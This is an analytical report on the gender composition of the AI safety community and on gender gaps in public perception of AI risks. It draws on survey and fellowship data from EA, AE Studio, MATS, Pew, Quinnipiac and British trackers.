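# Gender composition of the AI safety community and gender gaps in AI risk perception

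## What is the question, and what does one need to know first?

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the people who work on it are men. In the survey behind AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among technical researchers. In many opinion polls of the general public, women are more worried about AI than men, or expect worse outcomes from it. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) describes this pattern as consistent across American surveys of adults, and Peck's *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (2026) reports another survey with the same result.

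Together, the two observations raise the question of whether the field's gender composition affects which dangers from AI it studies and how much weight it gives each one. If nearly all the researchers, funders and officials who make these decisions are men, and men on average see less danger in AI, they may have chosen or weighed risks differently than a balanced group would have. But people who make a career of AI safety are unusual in how they think about AI, whatever their gender, so a gap found in a national poll may not exist among them. The gender gap in risk perception among the general public, any such gap within the field, and the field's overall priorities therefore each need their own evidence.

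### The AI safety community and AI ethics

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and organisers who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some do alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, write policy, or run the programmes through which newcomers enter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers from 35 organisations for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a study of the field's publications. The organisations include companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, small research groups such as Redwood Research, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints or posts on forums such as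 LessWrong.

These people share a concern with catastrophic risks, meaning possible harms from AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a community began to form around such ideas in the early 2000s and grew through forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. It drew heavily on effective altruism (EA), a movement that ranks causes and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It also drew on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most.

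The effective altruism (EA) and AI safety communities overlap, but many people belong to only one of them. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports that about 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many did so for global health and poverty. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, surveyed the two groups separately, with about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. These effective altruists considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. The two surveys probably disagree partly because AE Studio left alignment researchers out of its EA sample.

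The link between effective altruism and AI safety has also weakened. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a worried insider, describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies entered a field that had relied on one donor. A survey of effective altruists is therefore an imperfect substitute for a survey of the AI safety community.

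People disagree about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They find it appealing but argue that it clashes with how people in the field think and talk. Under that definition, a study of biased hiring software would belong to AI safety, and anyone who counted the field's members that way might find a different ratio of men to women.

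In practice, hiring software is more likely to be studied in AI ethics, the research community concerned with bias, accountability, surveillance and other harms that AI systems already cause, including discrimination, loss of privacy and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers from the two communities and found that AI ethics had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety mostly tried to anticipate dangers from growing capabilities. They also found that both communities were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist.

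The two communities also tend to explain the same failure differently. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions recruitment software that recommended fewer women for jobs. Based on how *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the two traditions, a safety researcher would look for a badly specified objective. Perhaps the employer wanted good employees, but the system learned to find people who resembled past ones. An ethics researcher would ask why the past employees were mostly men and whose interests the objective served.

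Advocates of AI safety and AI ethics also argue over resources. Critics of AI safety say that its focus on improbable, enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Chatham House has applied it to gender, saying that alarm about catastrophe draws attention away from the harms women face daily. Critics of AI ethics object that calls for justice and inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

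People also fear harms from AI that are neither current nor catastrophic on the scale just described. For example, a worker may expect to lose her job to AI in five years. A poll about AI in general will pick up her worry too.

### What a survey can measure

A poll that finds people are "concerned about AI" may have measured their worry, their estimate of the probability of harm, their estimate of its severity, or the priority they would give it for resources. Worry is how uneasy a person feels about a hazard. Researchers can ask about it directly, as in the survey for *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, in which women more often linked AI with concern and anxiety, and men with curiosity and excitement. Estimated probability is how likely a person thinks the harm is, ideally as a percentage within a stated period. Estimated severity is how bad they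 think the harm would be if it happened. Priority for resources is how much money and labour they would give to the problem when other problems compete for the same resources. Respondents to the EA survey rate priority using five options, from "not any resources" to "top priority", and in a separate question divide 100% of the movement's resources among broad groups of causes.

Suppose a woman believes there is a 1% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. She rates the probability as low and the severity as high as the scale allows. She seldom thinks about it, so her worry is low too. Yet she may rank it near the top for resources, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and she thinks few people are working on it. She is certain that chatbots will invent facts, but she considers this a nuisance that can wait.

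Effective altruists discuss this kind of reasoning openly. Pedersen and Moss report that respondents who were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact interventions tended to prioritize AI risks more highly. A community that ranks extinction from AI first may therefore include many people who think extinction is unlikely, and its members need not be frightened. For the same reason, a difference in how much women and men worry about AI risks does not show that they differ in how likely they think those risks are, or in how they would spend money.

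Many polls do not separate the four measures. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on society over the next 20 years, then combined the "very negative" and "somewhat negative" answers. A respondent who expects more spam is therefore counted with one who expects the end of civilisation. The question mixes probability with severity and does not measure worry.

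### How to read a gap between averages

A gender gap is the difference between women's and men's answers to the same question, in percentage points or in points on a scale. In the Pew survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to affect society negatively, a gap of 7 points. Even so, women's and men's answers largely overlapped. Among women, 11% expected a positive effect, 43% a negative one, 31% an equal mixture, and 15% were not sure. Among men, the shares were 22%, 36%, 30% and 12%. Adding the smaller share for each answer gives 11 + 36 + 30 + 12 = 89, so among 100 women and 100 men who answered in these proportions, one could pair 89 of the women with a man who gave the same answer.

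If you pick one woman and one man at random, the chance that she expects a negative effect and he does not is 0.43 × 0.64, or about 27.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.57 × 0.36, or about 20.5%. In the remaining 52% of pairs, either both expect a negative effect or neither does. Guessing respondents' gender based only on whether they expect a negative effect would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

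Answers on a scale can also overlap heavily when two groups' averages differ modestly, but the relative gap between the groups is larger among the most worried. If people rate their worry from 0 to 10, for example, men's answers might form a bell-shaped curve around an average of 5, and women's a curve of the same shape around 5.6. Suppose each curve has a standard deviation of 2, which means that about two thirds of each group lie within two points of their own average. The curves then overlap by 88%, and about 38% of the women are less worried than the average man. But about 4.5% of the women score 9 or more, against 2.3% of the men, a ratio of nearly two to one.

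The AI safety community is a small field that people choose to enter. If they joined simply because they were extremely worried about AI, the community would have two women for every man under these invented figures. The actual community is mostly male, so something other than general worry about AI must strongly affect who joins. Two possible factors are technical training and the social circles from which the field recruits.

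Chance can also produce a small gap. The margin of sampling error for all 5,119 respondents in the Pew survey was plus or minus 1.6 points, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). For a comparison between two halves of the sample, the margin roughly doubles, to a little over 3 points. The 7-point gap is well outside that margin, but the 3-point gap in "not sure" answers could be noise. The margin doesn't account for any difference in views about AI between the respondents and the people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Counting those people, the response rate was 3%.

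Surveys usually record self-reported gender, and often include too few non-binary people to report on separately. Pew's table has rows for men, women and all adults. If 1% of a sample that size (about 5,000) described themselves as non-binary, there would be about 50 of them, and any percentage for the group would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, or more. Surveys inside the field are smaller. AE Studio surveyed 125 alignment researchers, and men outnumbered women almost 9 to 1, so only a dozen or so were women. In their main statistical models, Pedersen and Moss compared men with everyone else, which puts women and non-binary people in one group.

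Worrying more about AI does not make a person's beliefs about its risks more accurate. For existing harms, researchers can check beliefs against records, such as the number of people who report sexual deepfakes of themselves. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a poll cannot show whether women, who worry more, or men are closer to the truth about extinction. When a question concerns the respondent's own life, both can be right, since a woman may be more likely than a man to be targeted by a sexual deepfake. There is also no reason to treat men's answers as the correct baseline. The Shorenstein Center found that women trusted AI less, and cautioned that higher trust should not be a goal in itself.

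### Three claims about the sex ratio

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh trace the tension between AI safety and AI ethics to disagreement about the nature of the risks, how much attention they deserve, and what to do about them. Arguments about gender in the field divide in much the same way, into claims about topics, estimates and responses.

The claim about topics is that a mostly male community studied some risks and neglected others. Chatham House's complaint about the daily harms that women face is an example. One could test the claim by looking at what the field published and funded, and at whether women in the field choose different subjects from their male colleagues. The obvious rival explanation is that effective altruists tend to rank causes by scale. A community that does this may well focus on extinction, which could kill billions, whether or not it is mostly male.

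The claim about estimates is that the community judged a given risk to be more or less likely or serious than a gender-balanced group would have. Testing it requires answers from women and men to the same question about the same risk, preferably from people who have similar knowledge of it. This claim could be false even if the claim about topics is true. For example, a field might ignore sexual deepfakes because few of its members expect to be victims of them, while its men and women give the same odds of extinction.

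The claim about responses is that the sex ratio changed whether people in the field found it acceptable to halt development, regulate it or rely on technical fixes, and who they thought should decide. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and still disagree about whether a company may keep building at those odds. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field that focuses on anti-Black racism, makes a similar complaint about who decides, though its concern is democracy more than gender. It objects that leading AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without public deliberation or consultation with the communities affected.

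Evidence for one claim may even count against another. Polls of the public suggest that more women would make the community more alarmed about AI, while Chatham House's argument suggests that they would turn its attention from catastrophe to everyday harm. Both could happen if a more balanced community thought extinction more likely but spent a smaller share of its money on preventing it. The sex ratio is also only one possible cause of any differences between the field and the public. Most of AE Studio's alignment researchers were under 30, for instance, and a young technical workforce with an interest in moral philosophy would differ from the public in its view of AI even if half of it were women.

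## How male is the AI safety community?

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so estimates of the field's sex ratio come from voluntary surveys and training programme records. These estimates vary a lot between groups. At one training programme, there were about two men for each woman among recent applicants and twelve men for each woman among the mentors a few years earlier.

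### The effective altruism movement

The largest of these surveys covers effective altruism, not AI safety. In the 2024 EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 68.8% of those who gave their gender were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary and 0.9% preferred to describe themselves, a ratio of 2.6 men to each woman. In 2014, 75.9% were men and 22.5% were women. Women's share rose to 29.8% by 2018 and has moved between 26% and 30% without a clear trend since. Their share fell by three points between 2022 and 2024, but the number of people who answered the question also fell, from 3,245 to 1,916, so the drop may only reflect a change in who responded.

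Women make up a larger share of the movement's recent joiners than of those who joined long ago. The survey team suggested that the movement may have recruited more women over time, or that women may leave sooner than men. Better recruitment alone doesn't fit the figures well. If newcomers had become more balanced and women had stayed as long as men, women's share of the whole movement should have risen after 2018, and it did not. But the survey cannot count people who have left, or distinguish women who left from women who only stopped answering.

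The sample is also self-selected. Nobody knows the true composition of the effective altruism movement, and the survey team suspects that less engaged members answer less often. Many effective altruists do not work on AI, so the gender ratio in AI safety could be quite different.

### Technical alignment researchers

In a survey that AE Studio ran in 2024, men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among alignment researchers and by about 2 to 1 among effective altruists. The company posted forms on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each response from a grant-funded alignment researcher or from an effective altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

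One LessWrong user, who had abandoned the survey partway through, doubted that the sample represented the field. The user guessed that respondents were mostly junior, often without full-time positions, and that serious researchers would not spend time on a form from a little-known for-profit company. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The company added that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work amounted to $160 an hour.

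This is a fairly good answer to the charge of inexperience, but it does not show that the sample was representative, because a single respondent was enough to put an employer on the list. AE Studio's newest respondents, those with less than six months in the field, also seem to have been closer to 5 to 1. If the critic is right that the sample was too junior, the field as a whole may therefore have been even more male than 9 to 1.

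A bias in the other direction is at least as likely, because LessWrong's readers are mostly men. In the site's 2011 survey, 89% of the 1,090 respondents were male. *2022 Survey Results*, which covers a much smaller round of 186 responses, put women at 11.5%. In the 2023 census, 89.3% of respondents said they were male at birth, which is more than eight men per woman and close to AE Studio's figure. AE Studio recruited its two samples through different channels, so part of the difference between 9 to 1 and 2 to 1 could come from differences between websites.

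The 2023 LessWrong census asked about both gender and sex at birth, and the ratio of men to women depended on which was counted. It was 4.9 to 1 by gender and 8.4 to 1 by sex at birth. Of the 558 respondents, 32 were trans women and 52 were women who were not trans.

AE Studio's survey was also small. About a dozen of its 125 respondents were women, so even a perfectly random sample would be compatible with about 5 to 17 men per woman in the population. The survey is good evidence that technical alignment research was heavily male in 2024, but weak evidence for the exact ratio.

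### People entering the field

MATS is a research fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with established mentors. Its winter 2023–24 cohort had about 4 men per woman among the fellows and 12 per woman among the mentors. There were 4.6 men per woman among applicants for that cohort, and MATS reported 2.6 per woman among applicants for summer 2024.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives counts for four later cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2026. In the table below, "passed" means that an applicant met the mentors' standard. MATS had to estimate this indirectly for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0.

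| Cohort | Men applying | Women applying | Men per woman | Men who passed | Women who passed | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 | 126 | 3.0 | 31 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 8.0 | 597 | 228 | 2.6 | 42 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 9.0 | 484 | 205 | 2.4 | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 2.1 | 76 | 30 | 2.5 |

The share of men among applicants has fallen steadily. The sex ratio among those who passed varies between cohorts because the numbers are small, but across all four cohorts 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. The mentors' decisions therefore changed the sex ratio little. Similar pass rates do not prove that selection was fair, since the women who applied could have been stronger or weaker on average than the men.

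These counts leave out many applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications for cohort 10.0, but the table covers only 1,373 people of known gender, including 25 non-binary people. Coverage in the other cohorts was 54% to 59%. If four fifths of the 837 missing applicants in cohort 10.0 were men, the ratio of men to women would be about 2.7 instead of 2.1.

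The MATS analyses also contain inconsistencies. MATS writes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its own table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. It also says it collected no demographic data for cohort 6.0, which appears to be the summer 2024 cohort. MATS had earlier reported a ratio of 2.6 to 1 for summer 2024, so that figure may rest on partial records.

The gender balance of other routes into the field is harder to measure. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, trained 3,500 people in 2024, but the yearly totals in its account of its history do not separate women from men. Data are also lacking for people working at AI companies and government institutes. AE Studio's respondents included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its results do not report separately on either company's safety team, and its list of employers includes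 no government institutes.

### AI research in general

If AI research as a whole is equally male, a male-dominated alignment field is less surprising. In *Voices of Her*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied about 78,000 AI scholars with at least 100 Google Scholar citations each. They inferred gender from first names, using only names that belonged to one gender more than 95% of the time. They identified 7,036 women and 32,074 men, so women were 18% of those classified. The method could not classify the other half of the scholars, including many with East Asian or Indian names.

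The share of women by subfield was 27% in natural language processing, 15.6% in computer vision, and 13% in robotics. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites workforce studies in which women make up 22% of people in jobs that involve AI and 15% of senior executives. *Empowering women diplomats to shape the future of AI in international security*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly estimates that women make up less than a third of the AI workforce and less than a fifth of AI researchers.

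AE Studio's ratio of men to women in alignment research is about twice the ratio in AI research generally, but its sample is small and the true ratio could be as low as 5 to 1. Alignment research in 2024 was probably more male than AI research overall and may have been about as male as robotics, which has nearly seven men per woman.

Applicants to MATS are much less male than established AI scholars. Part of that difference could be generational, since a scholar needs time to collect 100 citations. Ding and colleagues found that women's share of AI scholars had risen over the years, but only to about 18%.

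### Research, governance, operations and leadership

When the EA Survey asked respondents about their main strategy for having an impact through their careers, 20.2% of men and 14% of women chose research. Combined with the overall ratio of 2.6 men per woman, this implies about 3.8 men per woman among those who chose research. The same calculation gives 4.5 for earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income), about 1.6 for building organisations, 1.5 for building the community and 1.4 for communication. The last three are the nearest available figures for operations and support work, although they describe people's plans across the whole movement and not the staff of AI safety organisations.

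Governance is probably less male than technical research. Women in the EA Survey were somewhat more likely than men to choose government and policy, but the difference could be due to chance. Women applying to MATS were also relatively more interested in AI governance and less interested in research on the internal workings of models. UNIDIR reports that women are about a third of the diplomats in most disarmament forums.

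Senior roles appear to be the most male. In winter 2023–24, the ratio of men to women was three times as high among MATS mentors as among the people they taught, and the executive figures cited by Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest a similar pattern in AI at large. Mentors also have more say than fellows over what the field studies. Until 2026, each group of mentors at MATS reviewed its own applicants, so they decided whom to admit as well as what to work on.

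### Why are there so few women?

Part of the reason the community is mostly male is that alignment research draws on people trained in computing, mathematics and physics. MATS has estimated that men are about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and about 60% in mathematics. If alignment researchers were a random sample of software engineers, there would be about four men for each woman.

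The gender gap opens before university. In a group of countries that award university places almost entirely on exam results, even among students who scored in the top tenth, women made up on average 34% of applicants to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) courses. The share ranged from 19% in Taiwan to 47% in Sweden. Since students with the same scores had the same chance of admission, these differences came from students' choices, not university admissions decisions.

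Competition can widen the gender gap at later stages. Bonneau and Dousset (2025) studied students preparing for entrance to France's elite engineering schools. They compared students before and after programmes sorted them into tracks, and those who narrowly got into the top track with those who narrowly missed it. A more competitive environment increased men's advantage in admission to the most selective schools. MATS is also very selective, making about 120 offers for some 2,200 applications in 2026. Men and women pass at nearly equal rates, so there is no sign that competition hurts the women who apply, though it could still discourage other women from applying.

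Training alone predicts about 4 men for every woman, or 4.6 if AI scholars are the relevant pool. Something else must help explain the 9 to 1 ratio, unless AE Studio's sample exaggerated it. The most plausible explanation is recruitment through particular networks. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS advertised its summer 2023 cohort on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and aimed other advertising at AI safety student groups. People who already followed the subject were the most likely to hear about it.

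Many people in the AI safety community come from online rationalist forums, where the share of men is even higher than among AI researchers. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 87.8% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many rationalist readers, were male and 12.1% were female. A field that recruited its researchers from such places would start with about seven men for every woman, before any further effect of training.

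Personal connections matter during selection too. In MATS (2026), a set of analyses meant to improve the choice of future fellows, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection more strongly than any other type of reference. They predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows only modestly, and mostly overlapped with other information in the application. Candidates without contacts in the field may therefore lose out for reasons that have little to do with ability. Gender often shapes such contacts in AI research generally. Ding and colleagues found that women made up 14.5% of the average female scholar's co-authors, but 9.6% of the average scholar's.

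If networks help to explain the ratio of men to women, widening them should reduce it, and the MATS figures fit that prediction. Applications rose from 878 in cohort 7.0 to 2,210 in cohort 10.0, while the number of men per woman fell from 3.0 to 2.1. The subjects on offer also changed. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* announced plans to reduce the dominance of interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and to support mentors in AI governance. MATS cautions that it cannot tell whether changes to the programme or to the pool of potential applicants brought in more women.

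Another proposed cause is the way women are treated. Evidence on this is thinner, because counts of men and women do not show how either group fares. BlueDot Impact's *An ambitious plan to get women into AI Safety*, an announcement for a workshop run by the career-advice organisation Successif, refers to "challenges unique to women". This suggests that people who advise women on entering the field see obstacles beyond technical training, but the announcement does not measure them.

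Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed 1,260 people who work in AI and machine learning, of whom 796 completed the questionnaire. They asked about belonging, pay, misconduct, and microaggressions, meaning subtle slights against members of marginalised groups. Underrepresented groups reported worse experiences, and the problems of disabled employees stood out. The researchers advertised the survey mainly at a large machine-learning conference and through associations for women and minorities in AI, and warned that people who cared about the subject were more likely to answer. The survey makes poor treatment a credible reason for women to avoid or leave AI work in general, but it doesn't show whether AI safety organisations are better or worse places for women than other AI employers.

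### Not entering, or leaving?

A field can be mostly male because few women enter or because women leave faster than men, and the remedies differ. Broader advertising would help bring in more women, but would do little good if they then left at a high rate.

The evidence that few women enter the field is stronger. In winter 2023–24, men outnumbered women 4.6 to 1 among MATS applicants, before mentors had judged them or a workplace could have driven them out. AI as a whole looks similar. In the data from Ding and colleagues, women began publishing 0.56 years later than the average scholar, and the time between their first and last papers was 0.60 years shorter. Only the difference, about two weeks, could come from women stopping earlier. However, the dataset excludes anyone with fewer than 100 citations, so it misses women who gave up research early.

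The main evidence that women leave comes from the EA Survey, where newer cohorts contain more women but the overall share of women does not rise. The survey covers the whole EA movement, so it cannot show whether women leave AI safety in particular.

The recent change in MATS applicants offers a way to test this. Suppose a field has 900 men and 100 women, and each year gains 200 people at a ratio of 2.5 men per woman. If nobody leaves, it will have 4.9 men per woman after three years, down from 9. People also enter the real field by other routes, and its size is uncertain, but if a new survey like AE Studio's still found nine men per woman in 2027, women would probably be leaving faster than men or failing to find jobs after their training. For now, the ratio of 12 to 1 among mentors does not settle the matter, because it could arise either from senior researchers having entered when the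 field was smaller and probably more male, or from women steadily leaving.

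## Do women worry more about AI than men, and about which risks?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, women were 7 percentage points more likely than men to expect AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. Women were also more likely to expect AI to affect them personally in a negative way (33% of women and 27% of men) and less likely to expect a positive personal effect (17% of women and 29% of men). Another 27% of each expected an equal mixture, and 22% of women and 16% of men were not sure.

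The gender gap is wider in optimism about AI than in pessimism. The share of women who expected AI to be good for them personally was 12 percentage points lower than the share of men. The share who expected it to be bad was six points higher among women, as was the share who were unsure. Women were also more likely to think AI was advancing too quickly (68% against 58%) and less likely to think the pace was about right (14% against 23%). Pew reports similar differences in surveys of teenagers and of AI experts.

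The gap is larger when people are asked directly how worried they are. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. Only 12% of women were not so concerned or not concerned at all, compared with 25% of men. Most men were still worried. Worry has also grown among Americans overall. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021.

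Over the same period, women nearly caught up with men in using chatbots. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew Research Center that they had ever used one. In 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they used them, though Pew had changed the question slightly, which may account for some of the rise. Men still use chatbots more intensively (27% daily, against 20% of women) and are more likely to say that chatbots help their productivity. Women remain more pessimistic about the technology, even though they are now about as likely as men to have used it.

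### Which risks worry women more?

The size of the gap depends heavily on the risk. In October 2025 the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) asked 803 adults in Maryland how concerned they were about seven AI-related issues. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) compares the shares of women and men who were "very" concerned. The share was 17 points higher among women for the replacement of jobs (67% against 50%), 16 points higher for the effect on education and critical thinking (72% against 56%), 12 points higher for the environmental impact of data centres, and 11 points higher for facial recognition in policing. The shares were almost equal for the decline of face-to-face contact (57% of women, 55% of men) and for identity theft and impersonation (84% and 82%). For misinformation and propaganda, the share was slightly higher among men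 (87% against 84%).

The odds of a woman being very concerned about jobs were about twice a man's, but for identity theft they were only about 1.15 times as high. A ceiling effect does not explain this difference, even though a question on which 84% of people are very concerned leaves little room for a gap. The slight reversal on misinformation is well within the margin of error. The poll covers a single state, and the pollsters put these questions only to people who had heard at least a little about AI.

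*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) compares more risks, using British data. It analyses two waves of the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker, a government survey with 9,172 respondents in 2023 and 2024. For the 2024 wave, it lists how many people named each risk of AI and what share of them were women. Women were 51.7% of the 4,927 people in this comparison, so a higher share means that women were more likely than men to name the risk. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

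| Risk | People naming it | Women's share of them | Women naming it | Men naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion of creativity | 1,496 | 57.5% | 34% | 27% |
| Harm to mental health | 490 | 56.8% | 11% | 9% |
| Terrorism | 965 | 55.5% | 21% | 18% |
| Job loss | 1,864 | 54.0% | 40% | 36% |
| AI that cannot be explained | 903 | 52.9% | 19% | 18% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 50.5% | 28% | 29% |
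| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Lack of accountability | 1,027 | 49.7% | 20% | 22% |
| Loss of data privacy | 1,205 | 49.2% | 23% | 26% |
| Climate impact | 426 | 47.7% | 8% | 9% |
| Bias | 676 | 45.8% | 12% | 15% |

Chance could shift women's share of groups this size by two to four points, so the differences for creativity, mental health, terrorism and bias are probably real. The difference for job loss is only just large enough to be probably real, and those for loss of human agency and disinformation may be due to chance.

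Surprisingly, British women were less likely than men to name bias, even though advocates of AI ethics often present biased systems as a harm to women. Men and women were about equally likely to name loss of human agency, the item closest to the AI safety community's fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. Many respondents may have had something more ordinary in mind, though, such as software that makes decisions about them.

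Women worry more than men about jobs in both surveys, but the gap is 17 points in Maryland and less than 4 in Britain. The gender gaps on the environment run in opposite directions. Much of this probably comes from the measures used, since the British figures count people who named a risk at all, while the Maryland figures count people who were very concerned about it. If men and women notice the same dangers but women feel more strongly about them, the Maryland measure will show a much larger gap. The surveys also differ in place and date, and local disputes over data centres may have made the environment a more pressing issue in the United States.

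Women were also more worried than men about work in Quinnipiac's national poll, where 74% of women and 65% of men expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Among people with jobs, 39% of women and 23% of men were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete. The widest gap in the poll was over health care, where 53% of women and 36% of men thought AI would do more harm than good.

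Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* is a smaller study that covered more futuristic dangers. It asked 403 Americans, recruited online in October 2025, to rate their concern about 16 issues from 0 to 4. Women were slightly more concerned overall, after controlling for age, education, politics and other traits, but all the traits together explained only 8% of the variation between people. Only autonomous weapons and inequality caused by AI had a notable link with gender. Each had a correlation of 0.17, so gender accounted for about 3% of the variation in concern. Superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), handing more and more control to AI, and bias had no such link, but the study listed only correlations above 0.15, so women may have been a little more worried about these issues too.

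However, Fox News reports no gender gap on inequality in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, with more than four in ten men and women expecting AI to widen the income gap. This is compatible with the result for the online participants, who said how much inequality concerned them, whereas the voters said what they thought would happen. Men and women may well agree about what will happen but differ over how bad it would be.

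Explanations for the gap include women being more averse to risk on average and more exposed to risks from AI. A study described in PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* emphasises these two causes.

### Does worry keep women from using AI?

Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's concern about AI's effects on society helps explain why fewer of them use it. In the British tracker, 15.5% of women and 20.9% of men used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. Among people who named mental health as a risk of AI, the gap between men and women was three times as large, at 16.8 points. Among those who also said they understood AI well, it was 45.7 points.

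The first of two further pieces of evidence comes from random forests, statistical models that combine many decision trees to make a prediction. Separate models for men and women in three age bands predicted who was a frequent user. An index of concern about mental health, climate, privacy and jobs was the second most useful predictor for women aged 18 to 35 and the fifth for men of that age. It ranked first for both men and women aged 36 to 50, and among older people it ranked first for women and second for men. The models predicted use only moderately well, scoring 0.61 to 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

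Another analysis matched respondents in 2023 with similar respondents in 2024 by age, gender, education and occupation. Among women aged 18 to 35, personal use of AI was higher in 34% of the matched pairs where the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. Among young men, the figures were 38% and 22%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better understanding of AI had a large association with personal use among young men, but a smaller, statistically insignificant one among young women. Training courses alone might therefore widen the gender gap in use.

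The study's appendix only partly supports the claim that worry discourages women from using AI. Women who named mental health as a risk used AI about as often as women overall (13.9% against 14.7% in the 2024 wave). The gender gap in this group is large because the men in it were unusually heavy users (33.4% against 20.4% of all men). Women concerned about climate used AI more than the average woman. The claim fits job loss and privacy better, since women who named those risks used AI less. The gap of 45.7 points is probably an overestimate, because it comes from a small subgroup and is the largest of dozens that the researchers compared.

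Stephany and Duszynski say their design cannot show cause and effect. The surveys questioned different people each year, and using AI may make a person more optimistic about it. Enock and Margetts (2026) found some support for this possibility in *Large Language Models in the UK*. They surveyed 2,002 British adults online in December 2025, and regular users were far less likely than others to say they felt worried about the risks of chatbots.

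Enock and Margetts also found that differences in use did not fully account for the gender gap. With regular use, age, education and politics held constant, men's odds of agreeing that they felt worried were still 0.71 times women's. For example, if 73% of women agreed, about 66% of otherwise similar men would. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), men scored about 7 points higher than women, and regular users scored 19 points higher than everyone else. Apart from use, gender was the strongest predictor of attitudes. The participants had signed up to a survey website, and 93% had used a chatbot, so they were more comfortable with technology than the country as a whole. This affects the overall levels of use and worry more than the comparison between men and women, since both were recruited from the same website.

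The American trend is also hard to reconcile with the idea that worry prevents use. Women nearly closed the gap in whether they ever use chatbots but remained more negative than men about AI's future. Many people evidently use AI despite distrusting its wider effects, perhaps because their work gives them little choice. In the British tracker, the gap in weekly use at work narrowed from 3.5 points in 2023 to 2.2 in 2024, while the gap in personal use grew from 4.6 to 5.7.

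### Extinction, a pause and regulation

Polls show substantial concern about extinction among the public as a whole. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov (2025) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37% in March. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, which again shows that people can think a risk is likely without making it a priority.

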